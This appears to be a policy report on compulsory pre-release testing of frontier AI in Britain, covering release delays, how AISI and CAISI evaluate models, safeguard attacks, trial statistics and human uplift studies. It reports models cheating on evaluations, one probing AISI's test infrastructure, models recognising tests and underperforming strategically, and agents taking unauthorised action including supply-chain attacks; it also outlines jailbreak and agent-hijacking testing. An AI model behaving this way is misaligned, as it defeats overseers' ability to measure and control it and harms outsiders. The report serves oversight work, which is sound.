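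The best evidence on how companies respond to European rules comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. The paper covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Researchers checked whether each release reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or never did, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

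Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. (The 68 appear to count a model twice if it was affected in both places, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26.) They attributed nine cases to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that was not ready. So Reynolds is right that companies sometimes keep products out of a market because of its rules. John Lidiard, a co-author, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should be "calibrated to the risk" of such delays.

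But the details are less alarming for Britain. It never had to wait for a model that was, at the time, ranked highest on a standard index of capabilities. The EU did once, waiting 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though software developers there could use the model from the start. Delays also became rarer over the years, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either market. Smith cites the 7% as evidence that regulatory friction "is already delaying" British access, but that figure is an average over eight years and does not describe 2026 well.

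The main regulatory cause of the delays was data protection law, especially uncertainty about whether companies could train models on personal data. Britain and the EU have broadly similar laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied. If that is right, clear rules matter a good deal to companies, and a testing law with a clear scope and a fixed deadline should deter fewer of them than a vague one.

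The study provides less evidence about AI-specific rules. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act delayed releases. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. No British or EU law at the time made companies wait for an official test, so the sample contains no example of one.

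A law of that kind could also cause delay more directly. If AISI needed three weeks for a test and a company handed over its model on the day of the American launch, British users would wait three weeks. Handing it over three weeks before the planned launch would let Britain get it on the same day as everyone else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already give AISI models before release when the US government lets them, so their extra delay might be small. A developer with no such arrangement would have more reason to launch elsewhere first.

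Reynolds's warning is most convincing against a law with requirements that no other country has. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that Britain should instead align its rules with the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems and with the international safety commitments that companies have already made. It also recognises that the US government may treat any foreign regulation of American models as overreach, even if the requirements are familiar. That risk is serious, but Britain had no testing law in September 2026 and still lost early access. GovAI now thinks that American national security policy may be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

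### Objections that apply to any country

Companies may be more open with testers who cannot punish them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release evaluations, and such testing goes better when a company's engineers are willing to discuss what worries them. If their answers could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would want to read them first, and the company might then supply only what the law lists. Parliament can require companies to provide documents and a working copy of the model, but it would struggle to make engineers volunteer their suspicions.

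Governments can reduce this problem, though probably not remove it. They could keep the voluntary agreements and use the legal power only against a company that refuses. They could also give enforcement to a separate regulator, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes. The company would still know that testers had to report anything alarming, so compulsion would make it somewhat less candid. But the same group also criticises the present system because AISI's work has too little connection to regulatory action. A company's candour with testers doesn't protect anyone if it can ignore what they find.

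Another objection is that compliance costs entrench large firms. A company with thousands of staff can assign ten of them to official tests, while a challenger with one product may lose its lead during a month's delay. GovAI's findings on this are mixed. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, had the highest rate of delayed or withheld releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK, so a large legal department does not guarantee a punctual launch. But GovAI suggests that delays may have fallen partly because companies developed mature compliance teams, which a new entrant lacks. All four companies in the sample are large, so the study provides no evidence of how smaller ones fared.

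The usual way to protect new entrants is to exempt small developers. California's law, for example, exempts them from its main duties. But this can miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. A government can also lower developers' costs by paying for the tests itself and setting a deadline, so that a company with little money knows how long it must wait.

Some critics think the science is too young to write into law. Experts do disagree. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, calls AI safety an emerging concept and notes continuing disputes over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. If Parliament fixed a list of tests and pass marks today, the list could be obsolete before the first court case ended.

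This is a strong argument against a statutory pass mark but a much weaker one against a right to test. A law can require companies to submit their models and leave the choice of tests to the institute, which can change its methods as it learns. Testing every leading model would also give AISI more data for a young science than testing only those that companies choose to share. The first gap on the committee's list is a harder problem. If nobody has decided how much risk is acceptable, officials could compel a test, get a clear result and still not know how to respond.

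### What a country without frontier developers can do

The most direct method is to make testing a condition of entering the market. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, covering companies that offer models in the EU wherever they are based. The threat of exclusion is stronger in the EU, which has about 450 million people, than in Britain, which has about 70 million. A smaller country can apply the condition to a narrower market in which it is an important customer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set assurance requirements for AI in critical national infrastructure, and that the national accreditation body certify British firms to check compliance. A developer that refused would lose those contracts but could still sell to everyone else, so the country would risk much less by insisting.

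Governments can also test together. An international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean experts led its first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which let the institutes compare their methods. They needed no company's permission to test the model because it was open-weight. Joint testing saves effort and makes results easier to compare, but it does not by itself give any member access to an unreleased model.

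It could do so if one partner had legal powers and could share what it learned. *Looking ahead* (2025), which examines how the EU AI Office and AISI might work together, recommends close coordination on some aspects of evaluation, including common metrics, a clear division of responsibilities and regular meetings to interpret results. It recommends simpler exchanges of information on incidents, and separate work where confidentiality or different priorities require it. Confidentiality is likely to be the main obstacle, because companies and governments will be least willing to share the most useful findings about an unreleased model. The AI Office's powers also mostly apply after release, so they would be a poor substitute for the early access that AISI lost in September.

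A third option is to rely on another country's test results. Britain already does this for some medicines, where its regulator can take account of approvals by trusted foreign regulators. For AI models, the obvious partner is CAISI, which is close to the developers and sees their models first. Relying on CAISI would cost little and would not delay releases. But Britain would learn only what the US government chose to share, possibly after US agencies had used the findings to secure their own systems. American testers also have no particular reason to check whether a model could attack the British health service's computers. A country that relied on foreign results would still want enough expertise of its own to question them.

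A treaty would answer Reynolds's objection most fully. If every large market required the same test, a company would gain nothing by avoiding Britain. Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" of common safeguards covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents the principle behind this as permanent human control over AI systems. The Commons committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention in the same year.

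The talks' prospects depend heavily on the American and Chinese governments. Butcher notes Trump's argument that American developers should largely police themselves, which is hard to reconcile with compulsory verification. Burnham has not ruled out introducing protections in Britain before the talks conclude. Some domestic law would probably be necessary even if the talks succeeded, because a government that promises other countries to verify the models on its market needs the legal power to obtain those models.

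## What does a pre-release evaluation involve, and what can it show?

A pre-release evaluation is a series of experiments on a model that the public cannot use yet. Most measure capability, which is what the model can do when a competent person tries to get the best out of it. Some test safeguards by trying to make the model give help that its developer has forbidden. Fewer measure propensity, or what the model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of such research, covering more than 30 frontier systems. But the methods are still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

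In April 2026, AISI published a fairly detailed account of its tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which makes those tests a useful example of the procedure.

### From a threat to a score

Testers begin with a particular threat because nobody can measure whether a model is dangerous in general. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the first shared guidance from the ten-member international network of AI safety institutes. It tells evaluators to decide why they are testing, then define exactly which ability they want to measure and what they are leaving out. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the threat was an attacker who has a model attack an organisation's network on its own.

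The testers then need tasks with a clear result. AISI used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack combines many in sequence, so AISI had also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control.

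Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, and it takes a lot of work. AISI explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in each attempt at the range. Its performance was still improving at that limit. Small details can also affect results. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt the developer had recommended.

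Elicitation can also go too far. If testers keep adjusting the prompt until the model does well on 50 questions, they may have found a prompt that suits only those 50. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends exploring with a handful of test items, using 70–80% of the items to tune the set-up, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final score.

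A model may refuse a task it is able to do, so testers often switch off some safeguards when they measure capability. CAISI did this for the American models it compared with GLM-5.2. The resulting score reflects what the model could do for someone who got past those safeguards, which may be much more than it would do for an ordinary customer.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

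These figures mean little without knowing how hard the tasks are for people. AISI grades its challenges by the skill they demand, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the range. The doubling time for cyber tasks that Narayan gave Parliament is also based on human working times. The Decoder reports that AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Errors in the human times for long tasks would make this trend wrong.

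Evaluators have to read the transcripts before they can trust a score. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved some tasks in a public hacking benchmark by looking up the answers online. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it examined for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. AISI uses the word for any prohibited shortcut, without implying an intention to deceive. In one case, testers had accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

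Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore combines human review with a second AI model that scans the transcripts. The review takes time, and evaluators may have to discard results. Cheating significantly affected a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator.

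Finally, the testers report what they found and how sure they are. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the test range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. With three successes, a standard 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate on that range runs from about 7% to 65%. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had completed the same range once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, three successes against one is not enough to rank the two models. Other results put Kimi K3 clearly behind the leading models of July. It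 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It also failed to produce the most serious type of exploit for any of 41 software flaws, while the best models did so for 20 on average.

The institutes do not always have this much time. They published the Kimi K3 assessment a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, and they called the results preliminary. Any official who wanted to block the release of the weights would have had to act on a selective set of tests.

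A capability score is mainly useful for deciding who should get the model and with what protection, and for warning possible victims, since it doesn't identify a fault for the developer to repair. AISI used the Mythos results to urge organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs.

### Attacking the safeguards

Tests of safeguards can lead to repairs, as they did in 2025 when AISI worked with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI began attacking the company's protections against biological misuse in May and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules.

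OpenAI gave AISI's testers far more access than a customer gets, including prototypes of its safeguards, a version of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. It also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and AISI would attack again.

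AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products and how it enforced its policies, and further trained the classifiers that detect dangerous content. It also fixed configuration errors that had let malicious material in or out without triggering moderation. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary attacker banned.

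OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting this as a success. NIST (2025) also credits the institutes' work with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. Still, the number of reports and the kinds of repair are specific enough that the testing probably improved the product.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and visit websites on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the agent and attacked the product after its release. Its staff found two security flaws but at first thought other protections made them impossible to exploit. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker takes control of an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent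 was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

### What a thousand clean trials prove

If testers put 1,000 forbidden requests to a model and it refuses every one, its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1,000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound. When no trial fails, this bound is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

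If the model receives ten million requests of the same kind every day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean about 30,000 failures a day, which the test could not rule out. The real number might be far lower, or even zero. But to lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

The same calculation gives an upper bound of about 7% for Kimi K3's zero out of 41. This bound assumes that the 41 flaws are a random sample of all software flaws, but they all come from the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, so the result may be a poor guide to other kinds of software. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on unstated assumptions like this one, or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

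Attackers are a bigger problem for the calculation, which depends on every request having the same chance of getting through, whatever happened to the one before. Someone who wants help with a weapon will read the refusal, change the wording and try again. Once a method works, the attacker can use it repeatedly and publish it for others. Evaluators can therefore infer very little about the next thousand requests from a thousand refusals of ordinary wording.

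CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show why the choice of attack matters. CAISI tried to hijack the model while it worked as an agent, using the best of 31 publicly available attacks for each situation, and none succeeded. CAISI also ran an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer against these than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones, a difference that could not be seen from its perfect score against the public attacks.

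The effort needed to break a safeguard is therefore a better measure of its protection against determined attackers than the percentage of requests refused. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The experts could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work may deter an impulsive individual but would be little obstacle to a well-funded group.

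Repeated attempts can also expose the attacker, because a company that notices the failures may close the account before one succeeds. A test of single requests doesn't measure this protection, which exists only while the company runs the model on its own computers. An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model can experiment in private.

### Why it is harder to show that an ability is absent

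If a model takes over a simulated network and the testers check the transcript and find no cheating, they know that the model can do it under those conditions. If it fails, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have used a poor prompt, allowed too little computation or made too few attempts. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, but an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts with it would almost certainly succeed.

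CAISI would have made this mistake with ChatGPT Agent if it had stopped when the two flaws looked useless. AISI's April report on Mythos Preview contains another example. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned readers not to conclude that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI then received a later version of the same model. By May, according to a headline in The Decoder, a new Mythos had cleared all of AISI's attack simulations.

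Limits on computation cause a similar problem. Evaluators usually cap computation to save money, but AISI found that raising the cap changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve and the apparent speed of progress. A finding that a model cannot do something is therefore incomplete unless it states the cap, because a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service may use more computation than the evaluators did.

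Evaluators can partly guard against weak elicitation by reproducing a developer's published scores. CAISI did this on two benchmarks before relying on its results for GLM-5.2, to check that its own set-up was not lowering the model's performance. This would catch a faulty set-up, but it would not reveal an ability that the developer had also missed.

Benchmarks become saturated as models improve, meaning that the best models score so highly that the test no longer separates them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". On one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, five models all scored between 97% and 100%. AISI's narrower cyber tasks are also nearing saturation, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scoring close to 100%, according to Help Net Security's *AI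 cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An institute that has only saturated tests can still tell that a model is capable, but not how much more capable it is than the last one.

Public benchmarks have a further weakness. Their questions and answers may end up in the training data, so CAISI keeps some tests private. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored significantly lower than the older Opus 4.6.

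A well-run test can also measure the wrong thing. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, and the model refused most of them. But when CAISI asked it to develop working exploits as an agent, without the malicious framing, it did not refuse in any of ten tasks. An institute that had tested only the 30 requests might have reported that the safeguards worked.

### Models that recognise tests

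A model may behave differently when its input suggests that it is being evaluated. NAAIMES treats this as a threat to the validity of tests, because a real user's request is unlikely to contain the same cues. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from showing almost no sign of recognizing tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

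Models can sometimes work out a lot about their surroundings. In spring 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sealed test environment on its research platform. Despite the engineers' initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

Tests of propensity suffer most when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model may behave well in a simulated office because it always behaves well or because it has recognised the simulation, and the results look the same in both cases. Tests of capability are affected less. A model that writes a working exploit has the ability to do so, whether or not it suspects a test, though a model that recognises a test could hold back and lower its score. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings, notes that some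 models can underperform strategically when prompted to.

Testers often read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, looking for signs that it recognises the test. NAAIMES advises them to report any suspicion the model expresses, but warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Measuring this unwritten recognition is still a research problem.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) uses AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. It finds that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If a model's written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what it is doing, evaluators will also find it harder to tell whether its good behaviour in a test was genuine.

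### Which risks have usable tests?

Evaluation methods are best for abilities that produce a result a computer or an expert can check. Cyber evaluation has advanced so far because testers can see whether an exploit runs. Biology is more difficult because testers cannot let a model help somebody make a dangerous pathogen and see whether it works, so they use substitutes. CAISI's biology benchmark measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right. AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Trials that compare people working with and without a model come closer to measuring whether it would help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

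Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. It could involve many abilities combined with a tendency to use them against instructions, and it might develop only after months of use. Evaluators can test for some of these abilities and tendencies. AISI has published one benchmark for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, and another for breaking out of a closed test environment. It has also studied whether models would sabotage safety research. There is no agreed way to combine such results into an estimate of the risk.

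| Risk | Tests in use | How much they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Hacking challenges, simulated networks, writing exploits | Strong evidence that an ability is present; much less about well-defended targets |
| Hijacking of agents | Public attacks and attacks tailored to the model | Good at finding weaknesses, poor at showing that none remain |
| Biological misuse | Sensitive questions, rebuilding of specialised tools, attacks on safeguards | Usable evidence on knowledge and refusals, with an indirect link to actual harm |
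| Self-copying and escape | Benchmarks of the necessary skills | Early evidence on whether a model could do it, none on whether it would |
| Sabotage and other unauthorised actions | Simulated workplaces, audits of behaviour | Useful comparisons between models, but sensitive to the scenario and to test recognition |
| Loss of control as a whole | No agreed test | Expert judgement based on the partial evidence above |

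The institutes' shared guidance reflects this unevenness. NAAIMES's first document covers only automatically graded tests, mostly of capability. Later publications may cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and tests of propensity, though the first document refers evaluators to existing work on agents. After meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members planned to give agents particular attention next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

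An accident at AISI that month shows how new the study of propensity is. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of cyber ability during which its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). In September it published a simulation to test for the same behaviour, and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Testers can therefore measure a dangerous tendency once they know what to look for, but in this case they learned that from a security alarm during a test of something else.

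### What could a duty to test mean without an agreed test?

A law could reasonably require an official test and a written result for cyberattacks. There is no test for loss of control that it could require developers to pass, but a right to test need not name the tests, so the law could still require developers to submit the model, hand over relevant records and cooperate. A developer would then break the law by withholding evidence, but not because its model behaved strangely in an experiment.

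A law could also put more of the burden on developers by requiring a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. A developer might argue that its model lacks the skills to escape supervision, or that its monitoring would catch an attempt. The institute would then know which claims to test, which is easier than searching for every possible danger. But a company can write a persuasive argument on weak evidence, and officials who found it unconvincing might have no measurement to counter it with.

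When resources are limited, France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends first settling what decision an evaluation will inform and which results would change the next step. This advice is relevant to compulsory testing of this kind, which a sceptic could fairly object is expensive and done only for form's sake. Some results would matter even without an agreed measure of risk. For example, if a model repeatedly attacked outside systems in a simulation, its developer could restrict the tools it may use or have people approve its actions. If no conceivable result would change anything, the experiment belongs in a research programme, and there is little reason to delay a release for it.

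A reassuring result would be easier to misuse. A minister or a company could present it as official proof that the model is under control, even though the testers had tried only a few scenarios. The law could prevent some of this by requiring the institute to publish its test scenarios, how often the model misbehaved and how often it appeared to recognise the test. It could also forbid companies to advertise the result as a certificate of safety.

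## Why is testing the model alone not enough?

CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent could let an attacker impersonate users because the product visited websites where those users had logged in. The same model in a plain chat window, without a browser, could not have exposed them in this way. Testing a model measures what it can do, but harm also depends on the product around the model, the people who use it and the defences of their possible victims.

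An institute that tests only the model will get the same scores whether the developer plans to sell it to ten hospitals or let anyone download it.

### The argument from context

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in March 2024. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never processes, so a developer could make the model refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all.

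They make a similar point about biology. Most of what a would-be attacker needs to ask concerns general laboratory technique, so a model that refused all of it would be useless to honest biologists. They allow exceptions for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. They first listed intimate images made without consent too, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented.

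Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the scanners that email services already run. They also want evaluators to assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. By that measure, they judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantially to the risk from fake intimate images. The first judgement was about the models of early 2024, and extending it to models that can take over a simulated company network would be rash.

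*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), had already proposed a framework that extends testing beyond the model. It has three layers, which the paper illustrates with misinformation. A capability test measures how often a system produces false statements. A human interaction study tests whether people believe them, which may depend on how the product labels its output. A systemic impact study looks for effects on a whole society, such as declining trust in the news, which depend partly on whether the country has fact-checking institutions. The paper's survey of evaluations that existed in October 2023 found most of them in the capability layer and very few in the other two.

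The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts, likewise concludes that the safety of these models "cannot be tested in a vacuum". It adds that existing evaluations seemed to serve companies' needs or academic curiosity, whereas a regulator needs tests of the particular applications it oversees. It also warns that a small change to an application, such as further training by a customer, can change a model's behaviour unpredictably and override its safety features.

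O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, which argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want developers to train models to refuse some requests, and O'Keefe does not think such training is enough.

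### One model, three releases

A simple calculation shows how much the form of release can matter. Suppose that people try to misuse a model, that its safeguards sometimes fail, and that the model's help is occasionally decisive, meaning that it turns a plan that would have failed into one that succeeds. Then:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that the safeguards fail × chance that the help is decisive

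The numbers below are invented. They describe the same model each time, so the chance that its help is decisive stays at 0.1%.

| Form of release | Attempts | Safeguards fail | Help is decisive | Expected harmful successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service with filters | 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Vetted users only | 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| Open weights | 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 10 |

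The expected harm from open weights is 100 times that from the public service and 2,000 times that from the vetted group. A capability test would not show this difference because it mainly gives information about the third factor. The vetted group has much weaker filters than the public service (a developer might relax them so that security researchers can work), but it still has the lowest expected harm because so few people with bad intentions gain access.

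The formula ignores how severe each success is, so it counts 0.1 expected frauds the same as 0.1 expected epidemics. It also assumes that each attacker tries only once. If every attacker on the public service rewords the request 100 times, and each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, 63% of attackers eventually get help. Expected harm then rises from 0.1 to 6.3, not far below the figure for open weights. A service that closes suspicious accounts after a few refusals would prevent most of that increase.

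The factors also affect one another. Vetted users are likely to be more skilled than the public, and a skilled person may be able to do more with the same help. If the help were decisive for them 2% of the time, the expected harm from them would equal that from the public service. Time also matters, because downloaded copies remain in use for years.

The formula also leaves out marginal risk. If an equally capable model is already free to download, releasing another adds few successful attacks, whatever total the table gives. The formula doesn't count the benefits of a release either, including those to defenders. And it covers only deliberate misuse, which excludes cases like AISI's own test in July, when AI agents attacked outsiders with no malicious user behind them.

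### What happens when people use the models?

The chance that a model's help is decisive is the hardest of the three factors to estimate. Researchers try to estimate it with uplift trials, which compare how well participants do when given an AI model with how well others do using only the internet or other ordinary tools.

AI can help beginners a lot on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study with 57 participants, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The beginners with AI still did worse than the models alone, so they weren't getting all the help available. AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible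 to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

Laboratory work has given a different result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and participants received no protocol or guidance beyond safety training. Seventy-seven of them could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of these 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

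Those numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference, since they are compatible with anything from a roughly fourfold reduction in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

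The trial's result was a surprise. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's outcome. According to *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish. Even well-informed people evidently struggle to predict from a model's abilities what beginners will achieve with it.

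Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used participants' conversations and notebooks to trace some failures in the trial to wrong advice from the models. Many readers had taken the trial as reassuring evidence that biology depends on manual skill that no chatbot can teach. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list on a computer, then join them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) produced the right result, which made the laboratory step look very hard. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right pieces with the right method, which makes the success rate at the bench as high as 41%. Many of the others had followed the models' wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models of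 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

According to Transformer, AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with help from AI. The trial by Hong and colleagues is therefore fairly weak evidence about the models now on sale. They finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and the reanalysis came out in November. An institute with a few weeks before a release could not repeat such a trial for every model. It could run some trials continuously and use them to judge how well its quicker tests predict what people can do.

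AISI commissioned a similar trial on hacking. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 participants to attempt three multi-step attacks between September 2025 and January 2026, and gave half of them AI tools. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for participants with technical experience, but most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant. The AI tools refused requests from half of the participants who had them, and 40% of those participants needed three or more further messages to continue. The trial therefore partly tested safeguards, which Hong and colleagues had largely removed in theirs. All the models Aguirre and colleagues name predate Claude Mythos Preview,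 which can carry out a long attack on its own and so requires much less of its user.

How much a model appears to help an attacker depends on what it is compared with. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights had people with a little scientific education plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on paper. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Some of the model's help was rated equal to an expert's instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. So a model can give expert-level instructions without making its users' plans much better than public tools would. The researchers also caution that they tested the model under controlled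 conditions before release, and that their results do not describe how the deployed product behaves.

Reflection, another developer, compared its new model with an existing rival, Kimi K3, to judge how much risk a release would add. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with one model or the other, without knowing which. The trial was too small for statistical significance and included no laboratory work. The comparison makes sense for a single release, but if every developer uses it, each model may add only slightly to the risk of the last one, and no developer would have to account for the total.

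### Software can change what a model can do

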